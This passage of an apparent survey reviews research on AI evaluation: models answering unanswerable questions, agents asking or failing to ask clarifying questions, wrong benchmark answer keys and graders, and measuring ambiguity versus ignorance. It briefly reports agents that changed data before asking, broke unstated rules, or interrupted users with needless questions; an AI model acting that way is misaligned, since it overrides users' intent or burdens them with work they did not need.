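Models often answer questions that they should query, and training them to reason at length has tended to make this worse. Fan and colleagues removed one necessary number from each of 582 GSM8K problems, checked by hand that the results were unsolvable, and gave both versions to a range of models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing | Noticed and declined |
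|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

Unlike GPT-4o, the other three models write out long reasoning before they answer. They used two to four times as many tokens on the unsolvable versions, and two of them declined less often than GPT-4o. The third, o1, declined most often of all, so a model can reason at length without this failure. DeepSeek-R1 declined 84% of the time on an easier set, where the question was unrelated to the story before it. Fan and colleagues report that reasoning models often identified the gap early but continued anyway, rereading the question and guessing what the user meant.

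Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar pattern across more kinds of question. They tested 20 models on over 35,000 unanswerable questions and used a language model to classify each response as an abstention or not. Its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. Two models trained further for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Giving them more tokens to reason with generally lowered abstention further, even though it raised accuracy on ordinary problems.

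All of these models are now old. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on newer but small open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and added human participants. The 83 people included in the analysis distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance and spent about as long on each kind. The reasoning models abstained less reliably than the people, even though their prompt warned that information might be missing and the models had identified the gap in the question within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning.

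A model's failure to mention missing information is reducible if the model has already detected that the information is missing. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four of the models with a reward that penalised reasoning past the point where the model had determined whether anything was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter.

The strongest evidence from recent large models concerns flawed premises. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on designs for beams and disks, 40 of which had a mechanical flaw. When asked only whether each design was feasible, the model rejected all 40 flawed designs and none of the valid ones. When asked for a full answer, it accepted 21 of the flawed designs with one prompt and 20 with another. The model could recognize the flaws, but it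 didn't reliably do so when asked for a calculation.

Like the refusal rates for photographs, these abstention scores don't measure the irreducible error floor. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench labels questions only as answerable or unanswerable. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that such labels describe the question and are the same for every model, so they don't explain why a particular model couldn't answer.

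### Agents that can ask

An agent working through a multi-step task can ask the user a question partway through, and a truthful answer lowers the irreducible error, as it would in Group D.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by deleting one or two details from the instructions for tasks that agents could usually do. Agents attempted each altered task with and without a tool for asking questions. A language model with the original instructions played the user and answered only questions about the deleted details. The table gives pass@3. MCP-Atlas tests the use of online tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of real software bugs.

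| Benchmark and model | Full instructions | Details deleted | Deleted, may ask | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |

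Even with three attempts to guess the missing detail, agents' success on MCP-Atlas fell by more than half. Asking for it recovered 21 to 32 points. The agents could evidently do these tasks once they had the information, so most of the recovered failures came from incomplete instructions rather than a lack of skill. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and did not improve.

The size of the drop depends on how Pu and colleagues selected the tasks, so it isn't a natural rate. They first tested agents on each altered task, then chose a mix in which agents had failed every trial attempt on half of the MCP-Atlas tasks.

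*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 versions, on 48 computer tasks. Each task came with full instructions and in six weakened versions, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either vague or absent. The models ran in four *harnesses*, the software that manages an agent's tools and memory, for 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded if the agent finished the intended task and broke none of its constraints, including any left out of the weakened instructions.

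Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate the effect of an answer, the team replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the same task with full instructions.

| Instructions | Success observed | Estimated success with replies |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 76.5% | – |
| Goal vague | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal absent | 12.5% | 36.6% |
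| Context vague | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context absent | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints vague | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints absent | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Even with perfect replies, agents whose goal was absent would have succeeded less than half as often as with full instructions, mainly because in many runs they never asked. They asked in about 9% to 11% of the weakened runs in three of the harnesses, and in 27% in the fourth. The estimated gain was much larger for an absent goal than for a vague one. This is consistent with Pu and colleagues' explanation that a phrase like "the file" often leads an agent to a confident wrong assumption, whereas completely missing information is easier to notice.

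Constraints left out of the instructions are the worst case, because the agent has no sign that anything is missing. Agents finished 77.5% of those tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, and every finished run broke a rule the agent hadn't been told about. Some of these failures may still be reducible, since a cautious agent could ask permission before opening protected material.

The newest models don't reliably ask clarifying questions either. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who often left requirements out of requests for information. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of these cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, but no other model asked in more than 5%. Across all models and tasks, 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already stated. Asking also didn't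 consistently improve results. Within the same task, runs with a question went better than runs without one for four models and worse for five. Runs in which the simulated user's reply contradicted the task scored about half as well as the others.

*iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, found that agents word their questions well when they ask, but often fail to recognize that they need to. Training can improve their decisions about whether to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asks about 85.6% of vague instructions and decides correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, both vague and clear.

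In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levels off or declines as an agent asks more questions. Pu and colleagues varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When told that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to help, the agent asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When told that the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions and the score rose by 16.7 points, so the 142 extra questions in the first condition came with only 8.9 more points.

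Needless questions matter most when few inputs are ambiguous. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found that on ambiguous tasks, agents changed data before asking anything in 38.8% of runs. On clear tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped to ask a needless question 17.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 2.6%. At these rates, the invented assistant would needlessly interrupt about 147 or about 22 of the 850 users in Groups A and B to avoid 15 failures in Group D.

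### Whether context settles the reading

People rarely ask questions without context. When someone splitting a restaurant bill with friends asks "How much was it?", they almost certainly want the amount with the tip. If context usually makes the meaning clear, benchmarks built from isolated questions, or from instructions with a piece removed, will overstate how much error ambiguity causes.

Some of the evidence supports this objection. Pu and colleagues sorted the deleted details by type, including background knowledge, such as who "the team" is or what jargon means. Without asking, Opus 4.5 completed 91.7% of the MCP-Atlas tasks that lacked background knowledge, and asking did not improve that rate. When the missing detail was a file or a data source, it completed only 40.8% without asking, and asking raised the rate by 42.9 percentage points. The first group is small (the percentages fit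 a total of 12 tasks), but the difference is large. They also deliberately favoured deleting details that were critical and hard to guess, which increases the measured harm.

The other benchmarks don't show how often real users leave out details either. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) made vague versions of 500 software bug reports from a collection whose curators had already removed the underspecified ones. It left out naturally vague reports because they have no complete version to compare against. Tests like this can still measure how much a missing detail worsens a model's results.

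The objection has less force against the error floor, because the Bayes error already accounts for whatever context the system receives. If the conversation shows that the asker is splitting a bill, one reading is far more probable and the floor is lower. The assistant in the invented example receives only a photograph and one sentence, so context missing from those can't lower the floor, even if it is obvious to the asker's friends at the table.

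Context can also make one reading very likely without making it certain. If it raised the share of Group D askers who mean the first reading from 70% to 95%, the expected failures would fall from 15 to 2.5. All 50 questions would still count as ambiguous because each would still have two readings, and a worst-case bound based on two possible readings would stay at 25 failures. That bound would be ten times the expected number because it doesn't account for how much likelier one reading is. Avoiding this overstatement requires an estimate of how often askers mean something other than the likeliest reading, given everything the system could see when they asked.

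## Wrong answer keys and faulty grading mistaken for a floor

The answer key in the invented example has no mistakes, so all of the assistant's 240 expected failures are wrong answers. Real keys do contain mistakes, and a model loses the mark when it correctly answers a question whose listed answer is wrong. Neither more samples nor a better model will recover that mark, so the loss is easy to mistake for irreducible error.

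### What a perfect model scores

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 100 of them. A model that answers every question correctly matches the key on the other 900 and scores 90%. It gives the same answers on every draw, so its scores under voting and pass@n are also 90%. An evaluator who sees only these scores might conclude that the model's error floor is 10%, when it is zero.

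A less accurate model can score higher. Suppose a developer trains a second model on data with the same mistakes as the answer key. It correctly answers 855 of the 900 questions with a correct key and gives the key's wrong answer on 70 of the other 100. It scores 92.5%, although at most 88.5% of its answers are correct.

If the key is wrong on a share e of the questions, then

score = (1 − e) × a + e × r,

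where a is the model's accuracy on the questions with a correct key, and r is how often it gives the key's wrong answer on the rest. The model outscores a perfect one when r is above (1 − e)(1 − a)/e, which is 45% in this example.

The highest possible r depends on the kind of mistake. If a typist slipped at random while entering the key, nothing in the input predicts the error, and no model's expected score can exceed 90%. If the typist always copied the subtotal from one kind of form, a model can learn to make the same mistake and approach 100%. The Bayes error calculated from that key would be close to zero, but it would measure how predictable the key is rather than how well the photograph determines the total.

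Faulty graders have a similar effect. If a grader rejects a share f of right answers and accepts a share g of wrong ones, a model with true accuracy a scores a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g, so a perfect model scores 1 − f.

### A benchmark whose errors the models learned

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audits the standard test for classifying documents. The test contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against US tobacco companies, each labeled as one of 16 types, such as letter, memo or invoice. Seven student volunteers inspected every page over about two years. They found faulty labels on 10.5% of the pages: 5.2% fit none of the 16 types, 3.8% belong to a different type, and 1.5% fit more than one. Yet the best published model, LayoutLLM, has a reported accuracy of 98.8%.

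Both figures can be right only if the model reproduces most of the faulty labels. The test portion has 40,000 pages, and 4,317 of them have a faulty label. A model with 98.8% accuracy differs from the key on 480 pages, so it must match at least 3,837 of the faulty labels.

Larson and Leach measured this directly on another model, LayoutLMv3. On the 1,166 test pages that the reviewers moved to a different type, it gave the original wrong label 75.8% of the time and the right one 15.7% of the time. Identification codes stamped on the pages, which record where each page came from in the archive, partly explain this. Erasing the codes lowered the accuracy of image-based models by 11.6 to 18.3 points on the 3,553 test pages with no single clear label, compared with 2.2 to 3.6 points on the remaining pages.

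Training on the wrong labels made the models worse on other documents. On 1,002 pages from other sources, LayoutLMv3 was right 83.7% of the time after training on the original labels and 97.2% after training on the corrected ones. On the benchmark's own test pages, the gain was only 2.7 points.

The 10.5% depends on definitions that Larson and Leach wrote, because the benchmark's makers never published any. Nearly a third of the pages labelled "letter" count as faulty, and 84% of those that got a new label became memos. The audit describes the line between letters and memos as frequently unclear, so some of the 10.5% is disagreement about what a letter is.

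### The physics audit

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine why recent models failed on six physics benchmarks. The team counted a failure as a *model error* only if the question and answer key were sound and the model's answer was wrong. They recorded a *grader error* if the grader rejected a correct answer, and a *benchmark error* if the question or key was defective.

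One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent form √6P/18. One key gave −√2 as the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), but this ratio cannot be negative because a cosine never exceeds 1. The model had given the correct value, 2 − √2. Another question asked for an electron's time of flight without giving any distance or speed.

The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics consist of exercises and exam-style problems, while the other three consist of questions written by experts. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Scores are averages over four attempts per question, or five for the original CritPt score.

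| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% of 100 | 90.2% of 87 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% of 100 | 94.6% of 74 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% of 100 | 92.1% of 82 |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% of 202 | 78.7% of 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% of 50 | 87.2% of 49 |
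| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% of 70 | 87.5% of 54 |

On the first three benchmarks, the reviewers attributed only 4 of the 152 failures they examined to the model and the other 148 to the question, the answer key or the grader.

Extra attempts did little to reveal the problem. Before the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol's pass@4 on HLE-Physics was 55.9%, less than 9 percentage points above its average for one attempt. A reader could easily have concluded that the model couldn't do the physics in the remaining 44% of the questions. After the audit, pass@4 was 91.4%.

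The faults also distorted comparisons between models. On PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro originally scored 46.5%, 20 points more than GPT-5.6-Sol. After correction, both scored about 90%. Most of the faults on that benchmark were grader errors, so Gemini probably wrote more of its answers in a form the grader recognised.

### How the audit's design affects its scores

On the four benchmarks at the top of the table, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, and excluded those with benchmark errors. Flawed questions stayed in the test if the model's answer happened to match the key. This selection pushes the corrected scores up.

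The HLE-Physics score rose only because the corrected test has fewer questions. The original score corresponds to 95.5 right answers out of 202, and the corrected score to 91.2 out of 116. On PHYBench, the number of right answers rose from 26.5 to 78.5 even though the corrected test has 13 fewer questions, so better grading must account for most of that gain.

Excluding 86 questions is legitimate if all 86 are defective, but the reviewers often disagreed. They were physics PhD students who saw the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI. Two of them judged 84 of the 98 failed HLE-Physics questions and disagreed on 24, which a third reviewer resolved. On 13 of those, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model. If all 13 went back into the test as failures, the score would be about 71%.

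The 104 questions that the model had passed could also contain flaws. If 30 of them did, and the model had received credit for them on every attempt, removing them too would lower the score to about 71%. There is also some bias in the other direction, because the model had up to five tries at each question and one accepted answer exempted the question from review. A question with a wrong key could therefore remain after one lucky match and count against the model later. The corrected figure of 78.7% may be several points too high, but it's hard to see how these problems could bring it back to 47.3%.

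CMT-Benchmark, on condensed matter theory, gives stronger evidence because specialists reviewed all 50 questions, whether or not the model had failed them. They found defects in 30, repaired 29 and removed one. With the same grader, the number of right answers rose from 30.5 to 42.7. Some repairs corrected the key, which fixes a measurement error. Others added an assumption missing from the question, which changes the input and can lower the floor itself. The overall scores don't separate these two effects.

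The official key for CritPt, a set of 70 research-level problems, is private, so the auditors solved 56 of the problems themselves and graded the model against their own solutions. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on these before anyone repaired a question. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3% for all 70. Leaving out 14 problems explains little of the difference. The official score amounts to 22.6 right answers, which would be only 40% of the 56 even if all of them fell in that group.

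Most of the gap must therefore come from the official key, the official grader or mistakes in the auditors' solutions. Ansari and colleagues favour the grading explanation, but nobody can check this without the official key. They cite separate work by Anthropic, which obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problems and measured a score of 88.4% for its Claude Fable 5.1. That result makes mistakes in the auditors' solutions a less likely explanation.

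### Regrading the same responses

An evaluator can avoid these selection problems by keeping the questions and responses fixed and changing only the grading. Xiao and Cai did this in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) for several benchmarks in which models apply written rules, such as tax law, to individual cases.

One grader deleted decimal points before reading an amount. It read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and rejected it, although the reference answer was $259,487 and the rule allowed an error of about 10%. The same grader could never accept an answer of zero. Fixing both faults raised the number of accepted answers for each of three models from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91.

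On another benchmark, RuleArena Tax, the program that generated the key ignored an instruction to enter zero when a subtraction gave a negative result. Fixing this changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Gemma 4 31B gained 25 accepted answers and lost none. Haiku 5.5 gained 16 and lost one, a response that had happened to reach the old key's wrong total.

Correcting a grader can also lower scores. The official scoring program for ConditionalQA, a test about policy documents, skipped any question that a model had not usably answered. When Xiao and Cai counted those questions as failures, Gemma's score fell from 58.0% to 47.2%. They also wrote test replies for an office task in which an agent must tell managers whether their budgets are sufficient. The grader gave full credit to replies that reached the wrong conclusion, as long as the total cost was right.

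Some answer keys give conflicting labels to identical inputs. In the test portion of PolicyGuardBench, where models judge whether an agent broke a rule, 143 of the 11,545 records fall into 60 groups, each with identical inputs but conflicting labels. A system that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 of those labels, or 0.5% of the test. This minimum is a measurement fault if the labels are simply inconsistent, but it is a real floor for systems that see only the summaries provided if the correct labels depend on details those summaries left out.

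### Finding wrong labels from model disagreement

Experts are too expensive to check every label on a large benchmark, so auditors often use models to choose which ones to check. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, adapted a method from the analysis of exams. They collected the responses of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, and assumed that a model of ability θ matches the key on a given question with probability

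c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The parameter b is the question's difficulty, and the parameter a measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. Very weak models match the key with probability c and very strong ones with probability d.

When a hard question has a correct key, the best models begin to find the answer, so d is close to 1. Better models are less likely to match a wrong key. Land and Bikel therefore fitted the curve to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged the question if the second curve fitted better.

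The method flagged 874 questions. Among the 200 with the strongest signal, 95% had a wrong label. Of all 874, 81% had either a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged questions. But about 18,300 questions were unflagged, so that 3% is roughly 550 faulty questions, compared with about 710 among those flagged. The method is therefore useful for finding faulty questions, but counting only the ones it flags would miss over 40% of the total.

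GPT-5.4, rather than human experts, produced the verdicts behind these percentages by combining the judgements of several strong models. If strong models make the same mistake, their answers will differ from a correct label, the method will flag that label, and GPT-5.4 may wrongly confirm that it is an error.

Land and Bikel traced many of the errors to how benchmark makers had produced labels. Some had used an automatic rule, such as whether a response followed a format, and marked the worse response as the better one. Others had copied questions from older benchmarks along with their mistakes. Scores from Skywork-Reward V2, a model developers use to rate other models' responses, matched 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers had tuned it too closely to them.

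This approach depends on models that didn't learn the key's errors. Larson and Leach explain that automatic detection is unreliable on RVL-CDIP because a model trained on the faulty labels predicts them with high confidence.

Once models are accurate enough, a few wrong labels can account for most of their remaining failures. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, studied a task in which a system chooses the dictionary meaning of a word in a sentence. They started with 4,917 items that earlier researchers had corrected once. Eight configurations of GPT-5.5 answered each item, and whenever at least six gave answers that differed from the label, three lexicographers independently reviewed the item without being told which meaning was the current label. In one sentence about talks over "the past week", the label specified seven days starting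 on a Sunday, but all three lexicographers chose "any period of seven consecutive days".

The models flagged 363 items. The lexicographers' votes changed 211 labels and removed 56 items, leaving 4,861. The best model scores 95.6% on the corrected test, so it fails about 214 items, almost the same as the number of changed labels. A system that matched every corrected label would have scored only 95.7% on these items against the old labels.

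These corrections don't give an error rate for the whole test, because nobody reviewed the other 4,554 labels. They also favour language models somewhat, because a label could change only if GPT-5.5 disputed it. Mistakes that the model shared with the old key therefore remain.

### Real failures that remain after cleaning

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and blame every remaining failure on the answer key. Developers often retire a benchmark when scores reach 90% or 95%, assuming the remaining errors are noise. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tested this by building "platinum" versions of 15 older benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible. They inspected every question that at least one of several models had failed, corrected wrong answers in the key and removed badly written questions.

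The share of failures that disappeared varied widely. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, the average number of failures per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3. On GSM8K it fell from 10.1 to 5.2. On the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, it fell only from 16.6 to 15.0. In one Winograd question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it got full of ink". Several leading models of the time answered "it" was the pen.

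Some of these failures followed a pattern. A mid-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus to get 737 buses, then added one more because a school can't use a fraction of a bus. On similar problems with a prime number as the answer, it made this mistake 20% of the time.

The models in this study date from January 2025 or earlier, and there don't seem to be published platinum results for current ones. The physics audit provides more recent evidence. After the audit's corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol still gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts on 45 questions, including 19 of the 116 in HLE-Physics. On one question, all four attempts correctly found the values 48, 16 and 128 but then added their reciprocals instead of the values themselves. On another, all four used a wavelength that was explicitly excluded in the question. A vote over more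 attempts would probably not have helped with either question.

### Revised versions of Humanity's Last Exam

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, introduced Humanity's Last Exam as a test at the frontier of human knowledge. The answers to such hard questions are difficult to check. Ansari and colleagues cite an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

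The exam now has at least two revised versions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) systematically checked and revised the questions. According to Xiao and Cai, that version separates verified, revised and uncertain items, so reviewers don't have to give a firm verdict on every question. Ansari and colleagues write that models scored substantially higher on it.

The exam's makers have released their own 1,000-question version, HLE-Diamond. The index described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now includes it, along with a harder subset of a second version of CritPt. The firm's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) reports a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools on the original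 exam. The two results come from different models and different questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the revision.

### Cleaning can remove the real floor

Most of these audits treat wrong keys and open questions alike. Ansari and colleagues count a missing assumption as a benchmark error, and Vendrow and colleagues removed ambiguous questions. Philippov and colleagues removed 56 items, including 29 on which the three lexicographers each chose a different meaning. Removing both kinds of item makes sense for a test of ability, since a failure on the cleaned test is much more likely to be the model's fault. But users still send models ambiguous questions.

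An auditor who applied the same rules to the invented assistant's test would remove the 100 half-covered digits in Group C and the 50 questions with two readings in Group D. The assistant's score would rise from 76.0% to 79.4% and the floor would fall from 6.5% to zero, although the firm's users would still be sending the same photographs and questions. To measure the floor for those users, the auditor has to correct the wrong keys but keep the ambiguous items.

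## Telling ambiguity from ignorance on a single input

An auditor who wants to keep the ambiguous questions in a test first has to find them. Often the only evidence is that the model gives different answers when sampled repeatedly. The answers may vary because the input leaves the answer open, or because the input determines an answer that the model doesn't know. A better model would help only in the second case.

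### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Uncertainty is *aleatoric* when it comes from randomness in the thing being predicted, and *epistemic* when it comes from a gap in what the predictor knows. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces this split of total uncertainty to Hora in 1996 and to Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen in 2009. The terms then spread to machine learning, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reviewed attempts to formalise the distinction. Most researchers treat aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible part, so it corresponds to the uncertainty behind the Bayes error.

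The usual formula needs a collection of plausible models. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and average the predictions of all the plausible models for input x. The entropy of this averaged prediction splits exactly:

H(Y | x) = E[H(Y | x, θ)] + I(Y; θ | x).

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, and is usually interpreted as aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information I(Y; θ | x) measures how much the models disagree, and is usually interpreted as epistemic uncertainty.

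Ten models trained from different random starting points might each give 3 and 8 a probability of 0.5 when shown a half-covered digit. The averaged prediction and each model's own prediction then have an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero and the whole bit counts as aleatoric. When the same models are asked what year a minor poet was born, five might give 1871 a probability of 1 and the other five might give 1874 a probability of 1. The averaged prediction again has an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's own prediction has zero entropy, so the whole bit counts as epistemic.

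A deployed chatbot is usually one model with one setting of θ. There are no other models to compare it with, so the mutual information is zero for every question. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula then counts missing knowledge as noise. If a single model answers 1871 half the time and 1874 the other half because it doesn't know which is right, the formula counts that uncertainty as noise, as it does with the covered digit.

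Training several large language models to compare them is usually too expensive. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead gave ChatGPT five different sets of worked examples and treated ChatGPT with each set as a separate model. The average aleatoric score was 0.13 for both ambiguous and clear questions.

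Mutual information can also be misleading with a real ensemble. If all ten models learned from the same two contradictory web pages, each might give the two years equal probability, and the mutual information would be zero even though the poet has only one date of birth. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite case. Each member of an ensemble is certain of a different answer, so the mutual information is at its maximum, but the true answers are evenly spread and the ensemble's average prediction matches their distribution exactly.

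Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that disagreement also depends on how developers train the networks. Some kinds of training shrink it to zero while the ignorance remains, and with others it reflects little more than the networks' random starting values. In one experiment, the ensemble's estimate fell about a thousandfold while the true value stayed flat.

### Identical samples with different floors

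Tomov and colleagues state the difficulty for a single model precisely. Let p\*(y) be the true probability of each answer to a question and p(y) the model's probability. They define total uncertainty as the average of log₂(1/p(y)) when y follows p\*, and it splits into

H(p\*) + D(p\*‖p).

The entropy H(p\*) is the aleatoric part. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the true probabilities and the model's is the epistemic part.

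For the covered digit, p\* gives 3 and 8 a probability of 0.5 each, so H(p\*) is 1 bit and D is zero. For the poet, p\* gives one year a probability of 1, so H(p\*) is zero and D is 1 bit. In both cases, the total is 1 bit and the samples split 50/50. But every system will be wrong at least half the time on the digit, while a better-informed system could always get the date right.

Tomov and colleagues prove that no score computed from p alone can separate such cases. For any p, the true probabilities might be identical to the model's, which makes D zero. Or the right answer might be the one to which the model gives the lowest probability. With K possible answers, that probability is at most 1/K, so D is at least log₂ K. The score is the same in both cases because p is the same. Drawing a million samples gives a more precise estimate of p but doesn't show which case is true.

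The result also covers unanimous answers. When asked for Walter Matthau's first movie, Google's Gemma 3 27B consistently answered "The Gangster", while the reference answer was "The Kentuckian". *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives two possible explanations. The model may have lacked the fact, or it may have interpreted "first movie" differently from the question's writer, since the phrase could mean a first credited role or an earliest appearance on screen.

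The spread of answers is much more informative when every question has one right answer. In that case D is log₂(1/p(right answer)), and a model that spreads its probability over many answers can't give the right one a high probability. Hou and colleagues tested *semantic entropy*, the entropy of the sampled answers after merging those that mean the same thing. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, a randomly chosen wrong answer came with higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 88.2% of the time. This percentage is the AUROC, and guessing would give 50%.

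They also tested whether semantic entropy could identify ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, a set of real search queries that annotators had marked as ambiguous or clear. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 54.9% on this task. A score that predicts mistakes well on clear questions can therefore be nearly useless for finding ambiguous ones.

### Questions with known answer distributions

To test a score directly, an evaluator needs questions for which p\* is known and isn't concentrated on one answer. Tomov and colleagues built two such sets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, by counting how often each correct answer appears alongside the question's subject in a text corpus. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they counted 188 cases for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. For a question asking for one component of the fire triangle, they counted 31 for heat, 32 for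 fuel and 25 for oxygen. On these sets, the existing methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty did little better than chance.

However, the counts are a questionable standard for failure rates. A model that always answered "Elsa" would have a failure rate of zero, because the question asks for any one princess, but it would give Anna a probability of zero, which makes D infinite. The sets therefore test whether a score reflects how closely a model matches the frequencies of answers in text.

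Questions with several right answers and questions with several readings also affect the scores differently. *MAQA* (2024), which introduced an earlier set of multi-answer questions, found that the scores detected errors less well on those questions, but that the drop was much smaller on the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA. Its explanation is that most ambiguous questions still call for a single answer.

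*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that measured uncertainty rises for correct responses when a question has several valid answers, so a model that knows the answer can look as if it doesn't. But it also found that uncertainty often stays low on ambiguous questions, because the model picks one reading and answers confidently, as the invented assistant does in Group D.

A separate signal of ambiguity can correct for some of this. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding such a signal improved error prediction for every model, dataset and uncertainty score tested. The predictors had to learn from questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear, and many domains lack such labels.

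### Clarifying the question

Since the answers alone don't contain enough information, a method has to bring in something else. Hou and colleagues vary the question instead of the model. A language model writes several clarifications C of the input, and the system answers each clarified version. The entropy of the averaged prediction then splits in the same way as before:

H(Y | x) = I(Y; C | x) + E[H(Y | x, C)].

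The two terms now switch roles. Mutual information measures how much the answer depends on the clarification, so it estimates the aleatoric part. The average entropy that remains after clarification estimates the model's ignorance.

The clarifications for "How much was the bill?" might be "before the tip" and "after the tip". If the assistant reads both amounts correctly and the clarifications have equal weight, the mutual information is 1 bit and the remaining entropy is zero. The method therefore detects the ambiguity in Group D, which ordinary sampling misses because the assistant always gives the first reading. Adding the poet's nationality or best-known book to the question about the half-remembered date still leaves the model split between 1871 and 1874, so the method correctly counts that bit of entropy as ignorance.

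The experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten samples per prediction and 200 questions from AmbigQA. A second dataset, AmbigInst, contains deliberately ambiguous instructions that the team created with ChatGPT. The table gives the AUROC for telling ambiguous inputs from clear ones.

| Score | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 54.9% | 66.0% |
| Model's stated confidence that the input is ambiguous | 55.0% | 57.9% |
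| Disagreement after clarification by a language model | 71.7% | 81.3% |
| Disagreement after clarification from the dataset | 89.8% | 96.7% |

On AmbigQA, replacing the model's clarifications with the dataset's own raised the score by 18 points, so most of the remaining error came from the quality of the clarifications. The ambiguities in AmbigQA are often subtle, and some become apparent only after reading a Wikipedia page or two. A model that doesn't know a question has two readings can't write a clarification that separates them, so the method only works if the model has some of the knowledge whose absence the method is supposed to detect.

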